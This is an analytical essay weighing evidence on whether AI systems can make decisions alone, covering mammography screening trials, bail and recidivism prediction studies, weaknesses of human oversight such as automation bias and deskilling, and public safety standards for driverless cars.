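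In practice, radiologists may have the patient's earlier scans, her medical history and a colleague to ask. They also know that their decision affects whether a real woman is treated or sent home, and that most of the scans they read are healthy, whereas a test set often contains far more cancers than usual. Any of these differences could explain why the programs' lead disappeared. But missing context can also put the machine at a disadvantage. One program did better than 61% of 101 radiologists even though it had no earlier mammograms for comparison.

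### Two large studies of machines working with radiologists

Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, a program decided whether one or two radiologists would read each scan and helped them spot suspicious areas. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the number of interval cancers in each group. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening result, either before the next round or within two years of that result. The count doesn't depend on any radiologist's reading of the original scan.

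The trial found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, or about 82 and 93 women. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 35% fewer to 18% more with AI. The researchers had decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if they could rule out a 20% increase, so it passed narrowly, but the trial didn't show that AI reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (2026), a systematic review, reports that radiologists also had 44% less reading with AI.

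The rise in sensitivity is less simple than it looks. According to the same review, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Sensitivity here is the number found divided by the number found plus the interval cancers:

6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) ≈ 80.5% and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) ≈ 74%.

The AI group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, interval cancers should have fallen by much more. Chance may account for part of the difference, but most of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening or never have done any harm. Early detection helps women with the first kind but leads to needless treatment for those with the second, and two years of follow-up isn't enough to tell the two kinds apart.

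The German study, PRAIM, was larger but not randomized. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each could choose whether to use Vara's AI viewing software, a certified medical device. The software tagged the least suspicious scans as normal. If a radiologist cleared a scan that the software had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the area and prompted the radiologist to look again.

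When at least one radiologist used the AI software, screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 when neither did. Slightly fewer women were called back for more tests, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 safety-net alerts they saw, and 204 of those women had cancer. They rejected the other 1,156, and when the study was published nobody knew how many of those women had cancer.

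These rates rely on a statistical correction. Some radiologists read the scans tagged as normal in the AI software and then switched to their old software for the rest, so the women in the two groups were not alike. Before the correction, the detection rates were much closer, at 6.4 and 6.0, and the recall rate was higher with AI, at 44.5 against 38.4. The researchers tested the correction in several ways. In one test, they made a comparison where AI should have made no difference, and they found almost no difference. The result is believable, especially since it agrees with the Swedish trial, but it is weaker evidence than the trial.

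Radiologists made the decisions in both studies. The studies show that radiologists can find more cancers with a machine than without one, which is a reason to use machines for decision support. Neither study measured the error rate of a machine deciding alone.

### Machines reading alone

Eisemann and colleagues estimated what would happen if radiologists never looked at the scans tagged as normal, which made up 56.7% of the total. In their model, screening with AI would still find 16.7% more cancers than ordinary screening, nearly the same gain as before, and would recall 15% fewer women.

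The machine would miss some cancers that radiologists caught. In the AI group, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 scans tagged as normal, or one in about 7,700. In the other group, where radiologists didn't see the tags, they found 25 among 107,164 such scans, or one in about 4,300. The difference could be due to chance. But radiologists using the AI software spent a median of 16 seconds on a scan tagged as normal and 30 seconds on one with no tag, so they may have overlooked cancers they would otherwise have found. In that case, the model's estimate of how many cancers the machine would miss is too low, because it includes only cancers that somebody noticed.

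Other studies have compared programs reading alone with radiologists. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* (2023), which used stored scans, a program found 68.3% of cancers and the first radiologist found 68.6%, with equal specificity. A trial called ScreenTrustCAD set a harder test by comparing a program with two radiologists. The program alone found 98% as many cancers as the pair, with a confidence interval from 93% to 104%, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. This is good evidence that a program can match radiologists at finding cancer on mammograms, but not that it does better.

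General-purpose models did worse on a broader test. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025) tested radiologists, trainees and five leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 deliberately difficult cases. The radiologists were right on 79% of the CT scans, 98% of the MRI scans and 89% of the X-rays, and no model matched them on any of the three. Those models are now more than a year old, so the gap may be much smaller today, especially on routine scans, which are easier than the test cases. But it may not have closed, since misread images were still the main cause of errors in Google's exam of November 2026.

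A machine that works alone also has to recognize when it doesn't have enough information to decide. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026), Yang and Wu tested three models on 50 invented patients, each presented at four stages, from a quarter of the evidence to all of it. At each stage, a model could make a diagnosis, ask for one more fact or refer the patient to a doctor. At least two models chose different actions in 137 of the 200 situations. Gemini 3.7 Flash made a diagnosis 92% of the time once it had three-quarters of the evidence, while Qwen 3.8 asked for more in half of the cases where it already had all of it. The study is small, but it suggests a problem for premise 4, because a model's accuracy on complete case files doesn't measure how often it will make a diagnosis too early.

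Radiologists disagree about whether AI is ready to interpret chest X-rays alone. At the Radiological Society's 2025 meeting, Saurabh Jha argued that it already can, and Warren Gefter argued that it is not accurate or reliable enough. Hong, who sides more with Gefter, says that autonomy requires "zero hallucination", meaning that a program never invents a finding or an earlier scan. That would be a stricter standard than people meet, at least for errors in general, since Knowable Magazine (2026) puts the average human error rate in reading diagnostic images at 3% to 5%.

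Even a machine that beats radiologists may be more useful alongside them. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives Knowable Magazine the example of a program that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. Out of 1,000 nodules, the program misses 50 and a radiologist misses 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss only five of the same nodules. With the correlation of 0.41 that Shi and colleagues measured between people and models, both would miss about 32. Using both could therefore still leave fewer missed nodules than using the program alone, provided that somebody can tell which is right when they disagree.

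### Bail

American judges decide millions of times a year whether a defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home. In 2018 Jon Kleinberg and four other computer scientists and economists published a study of whether a program could make these decisions better. They had to deal with the selective-labels problem, since they had records of how defendants behaved only if a judge had released them.

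The researchers relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and that some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of 100. Because assignment is random, the two groups of defendants should be similar. The program starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released, whose later behavior is on record, and jails the 10 it rates as riskiest. It therefore releases 80, the same number as the strict judge. If 12 of the program's 80 commit crimes, compared with 15 of the strict judge's 80, the program has chosen better. Nobody has to guess how a jailed defendant would have behaved, because the program never releases anyone the lenient judge jailed.

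A comparison between a machine and a judge should have both release the same number of people. A judge who releases more people will usually see more of them commit crimes, but that may be because the judge thinks fewer people belong in jail, rather than because of worse predictions.

According to the estimates, the program could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. These estimates need more assumptions than the comparison of lenient and strict judges, because the program would release some people whom judges had jailed. They also come from a simulation, and no court had let the program decide.

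A program that predicts one outcome can also count decisions that serve a judge's other aims as errors. Suppose a judge releases a mother with a 30% risk of missing her hearing, because nobody else can look after her children, and jails a man with a 20% risk. The program would count this as a mistake, although the judge may have estimated both risks correctly. Judges may also care more about violent crime than about other offenses, or want to avoid widening racial disparities. Kleinberg's team tested both of these concerns and found that the program could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. They could not test for aims that the data don't record, such as keeping the mother with her children.

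### A court's risk score against people from the internet

In the same year, Julia Dressel and Hany Farid of Dartmouth College published a study that seemed to support the opposite conclusion. They tested COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. It had by then assessed more than a million people, according to Dartmouth's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018). They paid 400 people online to read 50 short descriptions of defendants each and predict whether each defendant would commit another crime within two years. The descriptions gave little more than age, sex, current charge and earlier offenses. The participants were right 62% of the time and COMPAS 65%.

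Lin, Jung and colleagues repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020) and got nearly the same result, 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. But they suspected that the original design had made the task unusually easy for people. Participants learned after each answer whether they had been right, which judges rarely do, and the descriptions contained only the most useful facts. About half of the defendants had been arrested again, so a person could guess without knowing how common rearrest was and not be far off.

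The researchers therefore tried other sets of defendants and left out the feedback for some participants. COMPAS was right 89% of the time when predicting whether the police would arrest someone again for a violent crime, which happened to 11% of defendants. People were right 83% of the time with feedback. Without it, they were right only 60% of the time because they greatly overestimated the risk, even though the researchers had told them how rare these arrests were.

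Predicting that nobody would be arrested for violence would also have been right 89% of the time, so this result doesn't clearly favor COMPAS. A better test is how well people and programs pick out the riskier defendants. In one set of defendants, Lin and colleagues gave participants ten more facts about each person, such as employment and drug use, and took the half they rated as riskiest. That half contained 58% of those who later went back to prison, compared with the 50% expected from picking at random. The half chosen by an existing risk score contained 74%, and the half chosen by the researchers' own statistical model contained 80%. In another set, the gap was smaller, with 57% for people, 62% for the score and 66% for the model. The extra facts improved the model's rankings but barely improved people's.

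Scientific American reported that Dressel and Farid's side contested these results. Part of the disagreement may be about whether to compare the algorithm with an individual or a group. *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid*, in the journal *Federal Probation*, found that an algorithm was more accurate than individual people but only as good as a group of 20. This would be expected if averaging removes noise, as it did for the underwriters. The individual is the more relevant comparison for bail, since a single judge usually decides.

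But none of these participants were judges. A judge has experience and can question the defendant, which might help, but also has to sort through lawyers' arguments and irrelevant details. Dressel and Farid showed that a widely used program could be barely better than untrained people when conditions favored the people, while Lin and colleagues found that good programs beat them when conditions were less favorable. Neither experiment measured whether a program beats a judge, which Kleinberg's team tried to do.

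### How researchers test the people

The same difficulty affects many claims that an AI model is "superhuman". *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 101 reports that introduced tests of how well models answer questions about images. About half gave no human score, and another 28% gave one without stating how many people took the test. Only one mentioned a time limit for the people tested, and only one gave their screen resolution.

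Kang and colleagues tested how much viewing conditions affect human accuracy by putting 960 questions to 120 people. When people saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterward, they were right 67% of the time. When they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked, they were right 81% of the time. Of the 20 models that took the same test, 13 beat the people who had only a glimpse, but only six beat those who had unlimited time.

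Unequal tools can matter as much as unequal time. Kang and colleagues showed people large pictures at a fixed size and asked about small details in them. People scored at most 61%, although the original report on these questions gave a human score of 99%. Some details may have been too small to see at that size. A model that beats people under these conditions might do worse than people who can zoom in.

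A small test can also produce a misleading gap. If someone answers 80% of 50 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points. Motivation matters too, especially if participants are paid to finish rather than to be right. Suppose a person who would get 90% of two-option questions right gets bored and clicks at random on a fifth of them. Their score falls to 82%, and a model that scores 85% will seem better than people.

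*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, calls for developers to state how many people took the test, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and how their conditions differed from the model's. These details would at least let readers judge whether the comparison was fair.

This criticism does little to weaken the Swedish and German results, because the radiologists were reading real patients' scans at work. It also does little to weaken much of the bail study, which used judges' actual decisions, made with more information than the program had. The 2020 experiments on reoffending paid participants for accuracy, so lack of effort probably doesn't explain why the programs did better, but the experiments compared them only with untrained people. The claim that programs read mammograms better than radiologists fails, because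 the advantage came from laboratory tests and disappeared in comparisons with ordinary work.

Testing people poorly usually makes machines look better than they are, so it can't easily explain the radiologists' lead in *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The models' age is a better reason to doubt that the lead still holds. The best-supported claim for machines diagnosing alone is that some programs find about as many breast cancers on mammograms as radiologists do. That evidence gives a hospital with enough radiologists little reason to replace them, but a hospital that can't find a second radiologist to read each mammogram might reasonably use a program instead.

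## Human weaknesses in supervising and judging machines

A hospital that doesn't trust a program to read mammograms alone can have it propose a result for a radiologist to approve. Courts, banks and welfare agencies often make the same compromise. A machine with a human reviewer has its own error rate, which may be higher than that of the machine or the person alone. People tend to assume otherwise because the arrangement seems to combine the machine's accuracy with a person's judgment.

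Suppose a machine is wrong in a share e of cases. A reviewer corrects a share c of its wrong answers but also overrules a share s of its right ones. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s.

If a machine is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who corrects half of its wrong answers and spoils 2% of its right ones lowers the error rate to 6.8%. If the machine improves to a 2% error rate, the same reviewer raises it to about 3%, because the reviewer now spoils more answers than they correct. Reviewing this better machine reduces errors only if the reviewer is more than 49 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

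### Four problems for a supervisor

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "ironies of automation". Companies automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, then ask the same operator to check the machine. She thought this checking was "an impossible task". In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues drew on her work to set out four problems that supervisors face, which they together called the control problem.

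A person supervising a machine may be unable to follow what it is doing. While someone diagnoses a fault in a high-speed trading program, the program can make many more bad trades. Supervisors can also lose attention. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when little happened on it.

The problem of attitude is that a supervisor learns to trust a machine that is usually right and stops checking it. This can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Experts seem as prone to it as novices, and training doesn't eliminate it. A second supervisor may not help either, because people tend to make less effort when they share a task.

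People lose skills they don't use. A supervisor who has watched a machine for years may be out of practice when it fails.

Zerilli and his colleagues concentrated on reviewers' attitudes, because a better machine can lead to worse results if reviewers trust it too much. Suppose a skilled person working alone is wrong in 3% of cases. A machine is wrong in 10% of cases, but its reviewers are wary and catch 80% of its mistakes, so the final error rate is 2%. A newer version is wrong in only 5% of cases, but the reviewers have come to trust it and catch just 20% of its mistakes, so the final error rate is 4%, higher than the person's alone. If a third version is wrong in 1% of cases, the final error rate is lower than all of these even if the reviewers catch nothing.

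They concluded that, with few exceptions, nobody should use a tool for high-stakes decisions unless it makes considerably fewer errors than a proficient human expert. Until such a tool exists, they recommended dividing the work so that the person has something absorbing to do. They also allowed, with great caution, tools so plainly imperfect that nobody would rely on them, but worried that complacency would return unnoticed as those tools improved.

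This test is strict because the machine must beat an expert, not just an average person. In 2019 they thought driverless cars were nowhere near passing it. Waymo's injury record now looks good enough against average drivers, but nobody has compared it with that of expert drivers. Most programs that read mammograms would fail, since the best evidence shows them matching radiologists rather than beating them.

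### Deciding together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Each experiment measured how well people alone, the AI alone and the two together performed. In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision.

Each difference is given as g, the gap between two average scores divided by how widely individual scores vary. People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 74% of people working alone. But people with AI did worse than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07).

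The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the person was better than the AI, adding the AI improved on both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding the person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the experiments shows this clearly, because it used the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI for different tasks. These were the error rates in two of them:

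| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 45% | 27% | 31% |
| Identifying birds | 19% | 27% | 10% |

When people reviewed an AI's answers, they added a net four errors per 100 hotel reviews but removed a net 17 per 100 birds. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgment over the AI's. If so, human review works worst on tasks people do poorly, which are also the tasks where the case for replacing them is strongest.

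Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same team published an update on generative AI, covering 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, though the researchers warn that this doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

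For the update, AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included the AI's performance alone. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular hospital or court. Picking the better of two scores after measuring them slightly favors that score, because it may be better partly by luck. But the gap for tasks where AI is much better is probably too large for luck to explain, and it appears in two nearly separate sets of studies.

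People differ in how well they use AI systems. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, a small and now outdated model, raised people's scores by 16 percentage points on average, and GPT-4o raised them by 24. The paper linked success to questioning the AI and checking its answers rather than passively adopting them. That's encouraging for anyone who trains reviewers, but the gains are relative to people working alone, so they don't show that reviewers improved on a good machine's own answers.

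### Overseers who ignore good advice and take bad advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a test by the European Commission's research center of whether human oversight prevents discrimination. The researchers recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs for a job or a loan. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a borrowed sum to repay, so the researchers knew how well each had performed. The professionals earned more if they chose well.

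Some of the professionals decided alone, and the others got recommendations from one of two programs. A "generic" program considered gender and nationality, and favored men strongly and Germans slightly. A "fair" program ignored both. The researchers told the professionals which program they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals didn't follow either program very closely, and they followed the fair one no more often than the generic one. Even when a program rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, but on average they earned no more than the people who had no program. The recommendations still influenced their choices. Professionals deciding alone had favored women, but this preference disappeared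 with the fair program and became a preference for men with the generic one.

The overseers gained nothing from the good advice because they ignored too much of it, and they followed enough of the bad advice to discriminate. The researchers described this behavior as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it does better than people, rather than automation bias. That fits how often the professionals rejected the advice, but it doesn't explain why discrimination changed direction. The programs may also have been less accurate than they seemed, because the researchers had no separate group of applicants to test them on. The task was to choose who was better at sums, which is very different from hiring a colleague.

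Other experiments have found stronger deference. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a laboratory study at the University of Washington in which people's hiring choices reflected the AI's bias. The bias fell by 13% when they first took a test for their own unconscious prejudices. In another experiment, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI, and their accuracy dropped significantly when the suggestions were wrong, whatever their experience. The EU's data protection supervisor cites this experiment in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) as evidence that automation affects human judgment. Shi and colleagues similarly found that people did worse on a model's wrong answers when they worked with its help.

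Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Providers of these systems must enable the people overseeing them to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that this is the only psychological bias the Act names, and apparently the first that any EU law has named. It also points out that the duty falls on the provider, although the provider controls only some of the causes. The provider designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the hospital or bank that uses the system decides how many cases each person must review per hour.

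Laux and Ruschemeier worry that providers will meet their duty by issuing a notice that automation bias exists. Such a notice may not work, since participants in the Commission's experiment followed the generic program despite a clear warning about it. A provider that wants to avoid blame could also encourage reviewers to doubt the system too much, and they would then overrule more of its right answers. It may be hard to prove that reviewers trusted or doubted a system too much, because this often requires knowing the right decision, and people disagree about what a fair hiring decision is.

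### Losing practice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of the skill problem. According to the review, researchers at four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies that experienced doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced a program that points out polyps. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the program was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

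The 2025 study wasn't randomized, and different patients or seasonal changes could account for some of the drop. A Norwegian trial then found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had the program, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3% of procedures before they had the program, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterward. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9% to 39.5% with the program. Their rate was 36.3% after they lost it, which was about the same as where they had started once the figures were adjusted for differences between the patients.

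Both results may be right. The Polish doctors were still using the program for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the program. Even a temporary loss would matter for a supervisor, who works with the machine every day and may have to take over from it at any moment. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the program than without it. If they paid it little attention, they were unlikely to become dependent on it.

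### Oversight as an excuse

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks weak oversight does harm beyond failing to catch errors. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasized that people must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement. He found little evidence that people can do what any of these policies require.

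Green argues that policies requiring human oversight create a false sense of security. Officials who would never let a faulty program decide alone feel able to adopt it because a person makes the final decision. One of his examples is a 2016 ruling by Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which let judges consider the COMPAS risk score in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion and saw a list of warnings about it. The court upheld the sentence of the defendant, Eric Loomis, partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to use one that isn't allowed to change any.

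Oversight can also shift blame, by letting an agency praise a machine's accuracy while holding the human reviewer responsible for its mistakes. Detroit's police arrested a man because of a face-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief and the companies that supplied the technology blamed the officers, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system are the most responsible.

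Green's argument that human review creates false security is persuasive for systems that nobody should have adopted. It's weaker for a good machine whose reviewers add little, because false security does less harm there. Green wants agencies to justify each system in writing, with evidence that people can oversee it, and to get public approval before using it. He would leave a decision mainly or entirely to an algorithm only if the algorithm had passed rigorous tests and the decision needed little individual judgment.

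### Reviewers who help

Human review does work in some places. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses a program to estimate how likely it is that a child will have to be removed from home, and staff then decide whether to investigate. Green, who is generally skeptical, reports an evaluation that found staff were able to overrule many of the program's errors. The writer Virginia Eubanks had earlier described some staff as tempted to adjust their own estimates to match the program's, so the same office may offer evidence both of people correcting a program and of people deferring to it.

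Some changes make review more effective. People are less likely to copy a machine's suggestion if they have to make a preliminary decision before seeing it. In one experiment, participants who had to answer for their accuracy showed less automation bias. An employer can also slip deliberate errors into the work to see whether reviewers catch them. This keeps reviewers alert and measures c, the share of wrong answers they correct, which most organizations assume to be high.

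Another approach is to give the machine only the decisions it handles well. Zerilli and his colleagues praise a system that New Zealand's public accident insurer was planning in 2018 for its two million claims a year. The program could accept a simple claim, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, without human review, but it could not reject any claim. A mistake by the program could therefore cost the insurer money but not deprive an injured person of help. Complicated claims went to the staff, who made decisions themselves instead of monitoring the program. The German mammography study also left the reading to radiologists and used the program's alerts as a second check.

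Requiring someone to approve a bad machine's decisions doesn't necessarily make it safe. An organization should test the person and the machine together and compare the result with each of them alone. If review adds nothing, the organization can improve the review, divide the work differently, give the whole decision back to people or let the machine decide alone. Weak supervision doesn't show which of these is best. With the hotel reviews, letting the AI decide alone gave the lowest error rate. But if the AI had been wrong 50% of the time and people had approved nearly everything, it would have been better to drop the AI.

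A low error rate for the machine alone also doesn't settle whether the other premises are true. An experiment with a few hundred ordinary cases can't show how useful a supervisor would be when a fleet of robotaxis stops all at once. A supervisor also doesn't always make things safer. For example, a remote worker in Michigan gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus.

### Seeing a machine make mistakes

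People also judge machines as voters, customers and officials, and their trust depends a good deal on what they have seen machines do. In experiments that Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published in 2015, people chose whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, including mistaken ones, were less willing to bet on it, even if they had also seen it do better than the person.

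In experiments reported in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice they thought came from an algorithm than to advice they thought came from a person. Experts gave the algorithm's advice less weight, which made them less accurate. These results are compatible with the finding that people lose trust in algorithms after seeing them fail, because Logg's participants generally hadn't seen the algorithm fail first. People may start with high expectations of machines and then lose trust when the machines fall short. Most people know driverless cars mainly from the news, which reports their crashes but can't report the ones they avoided.

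Dietvorst and his colleagues found that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could adjust its output. Allowing adjustments may be a good way to win acceptance, but they also tend to introduce errors, so the more popular system may be less accurate.

### Better than average

Some survey evidence supports Slotkin's view that drivers compare the machine with an inflated view of their own driving. *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?* (Nees, 2019) reports an online survey of American drivers. Most rated themselves as safer than average, and most wanted self-driving cars to be safer than they believed themselves to be before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one or allow them on public roads. Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan argued in 2021 that people's belief that they are safer than average helps to explain why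 they demand such a high level of safety from self-driving cars.

Drivers' belief that they are safer than average isn't always mistaken. In the imaginary country described earlier, drunk and distracted drivers raise the average crash rate so much that everyone else is safer than average, though most drivers still can't be safer than the median driver. A sober, attentive driver is right to hesitate before getting into a car that is only slightly safer than average.

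But that is a much stronger reason not to ride in the car than to keep it off the road, because other people would use it too, and some of them drive far worse. A careful driver is safer when a drunk man takes a robotaxi instead of driving, even if she would never take one herself. The drivers in Nees' survey applied the same standard to riding in the car and to allowing it on the road, so they may have been asking for a rule that puts them at greater risk.

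Surveys of tolerable risk also show that people want machines to outperform humans by a wide margin. Peng Liu and colleagues found that people in China wanted self-driving cars to be several times as safe as human drivers. In a 2023 survey on radiology by Anders Lenskjold and colleagues, respondents accepted a lower error rate from AI than from people.

Such answers might be snap judgments by people who have never thought about the downsides of waiting. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles*, published in June 2026, describes British workshops that tried to avoid this by giving participants time to learn about the subject and discuss the trade-offs before they formed a view. After these workshops, the researchers concluded that the standard should describe only the very best drivers. People can evidently still want high standards after some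 reflection, although we can't tell from a few workshops how the whole country would answer.

### A bias or a reasonable margin

Slotkin's argument for treating the stricter standard as a bias is that waiting for safer machines leads to more deaths, which matter just as much when a person was driving. Suppose human drivers kill 100 people a year in a city. Driverless cars would kill 50 a year if they replaced all human driving now, and 20 a year if they replaced it in five years. If the public waits for the better cars, 250 more people die than if it had accepted the first ones.

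One reply is that the figure of 50 deaths is uncertain. Suppose there is a 70% chance that it's right and a 30% chance that the tests missed something and the cars would kill 200 people. The expected number of deaths is then 0.7 × 50 + 0.3 × 200 = 95, barely below 100. If the tests pointed to 20 deaths, with the same 30% chance that the true number was four times as high, the expected number would be 38. So even someone who cares only about the number of deaths can have a good reason to ask for a margin.

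This reason for demanding a large margin should weaken as evidence accumulates. A large margin made sense when driverless cars had covered only a few million miles. It makes less sense now for injuries on the streets where Waymo has driven 271 million miles, but it is still reasonable for deaths, for freeways and for companies that publish very little. Anyone who would demand the same margin no matter how much evidence there was must have another reason, or a bias.

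Lack of control might be a reason to prefer a person to a machine. A driver can lower her own risk by staying sober and slowing down in the rain, but a passenger in a robotaxi has to accept whatever risk comes with the software's driving. It seems fair for her to want something in return for giving up that control. A pedestrian, however, controls neither the robotaxi nor the human driver it replaces, so he doesn't have this reason to prefer the human. Patients are mostly in the pedestrian's position. They can't make a radiologist more alert by trying harder, and they may not know who read the scan.

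Companies' incentives are probably a better reason for holding machines to a stricter standard. A driver who takes a risk may get hurt, whereas an executive who approves an unfinished update is not in the car. The company also knows more about its system than the public does and profits when people believe it's safe. If regulators accept any machine that is barely better than a person, a company has less reason to fix the remaining faults, even if the repair is cheap and would reach every car. This justifies requiring companies to keep improving their systems and give access to their data, but not necessarily keeping a clearly safer machine out of use in the meantime, since that allows accidents the machine could have prevented.

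In radiology, one AI program may read scans for a hundred hospitals, so a single flaw could cause the same error at many of them. That risk could justify part of the extra accuracy people demand of machines. But a hospital that has measured the error rates of both the program and its staff on its own patients, and watches for such correlated errors, would need a further reason to reject the program for mistakes it tolerates in its staff.

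### Judging one crash at a time

In *Statistically Safer Does Not Really Matter for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman doubts that the public will weigh averages at all. He calls a lower overall rate of harm than human drivers "table stakes, not a victory criterion". He expects people to read about each serious crash and ask whether they would have avoided it themselves. If they think they would have, the company loses and gets no credit for the crashes that never happened.

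Koopman's main example is a crash involving one of Cruise's robotaxis. A human driver hit a pedestrian, who was thrown into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi ran the pedestrian over and stopped, then started moving again to pull over and dragged the pedestrian along the street. Koopman lists five things a well-designed robotaxi should have done better. It had sped up toward someone in a crosswalk, failed to react to the collision in the next lane, braked too late and never called for help. Human drivers might have done any of those things, and the driver in the next lane had also sped up toward the person in the crosswalk. But no reasonable person would have driven off with someone under the car, and Koopman thinks people find that hardest to forgive.

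He imagines robotaxis that are a thousand times safer than people and cut deaths from 40,000 a year to 40, but all 40 are horrific and would look like murder if a person had been driving. He suspects the public might still reject them. He also thinks people could become more forgiving if the cars proved ten or a hundred times safer than human drivers, measured by fatal crashes. He offers no survey evidence for this prediction, but it fits what Nees found about how people rate their own driving.

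As a machine eliminates more of the mistakes that humans ordinarily make, a larger share of its remaining mistakes will seem stupid. Suppose human drivers would have 100 serious crashes over some distance. A robotaxi fleet avoids 99 of them but has four strange crashes of its own that any attentive person would have avoided. The fleet has 95% fewer serious crashes than the human drivers, but newspaper readers can truthfully say that they would have done better in four of its five crashes.

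Koopman advises the companies to stop relying on the claim that their cars are safer than human drivers, and to earn trust by being open and accountable. Cruise's lack of openness about its car dragging a pedestrian dominated the news coverage at the time, and a low crash rate could not have made up for it. But openness doesn't show that the cars are safe, so a regulator still has to know whether an honest company's cars hurt fewer people than human drivers do.

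Judging crashes one at a time is a poor way to find out whether machines drive more safely than people, but a good way to discover faults that an average hides. Cruise's engineers could not have learned from a count of injuries per mile that their software could lose track of a person under the car. The incidents that led California to bar Waymo from freeways likewise showed what the company needed to fix.

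## Reasons for a human decision that do not depend on error rates

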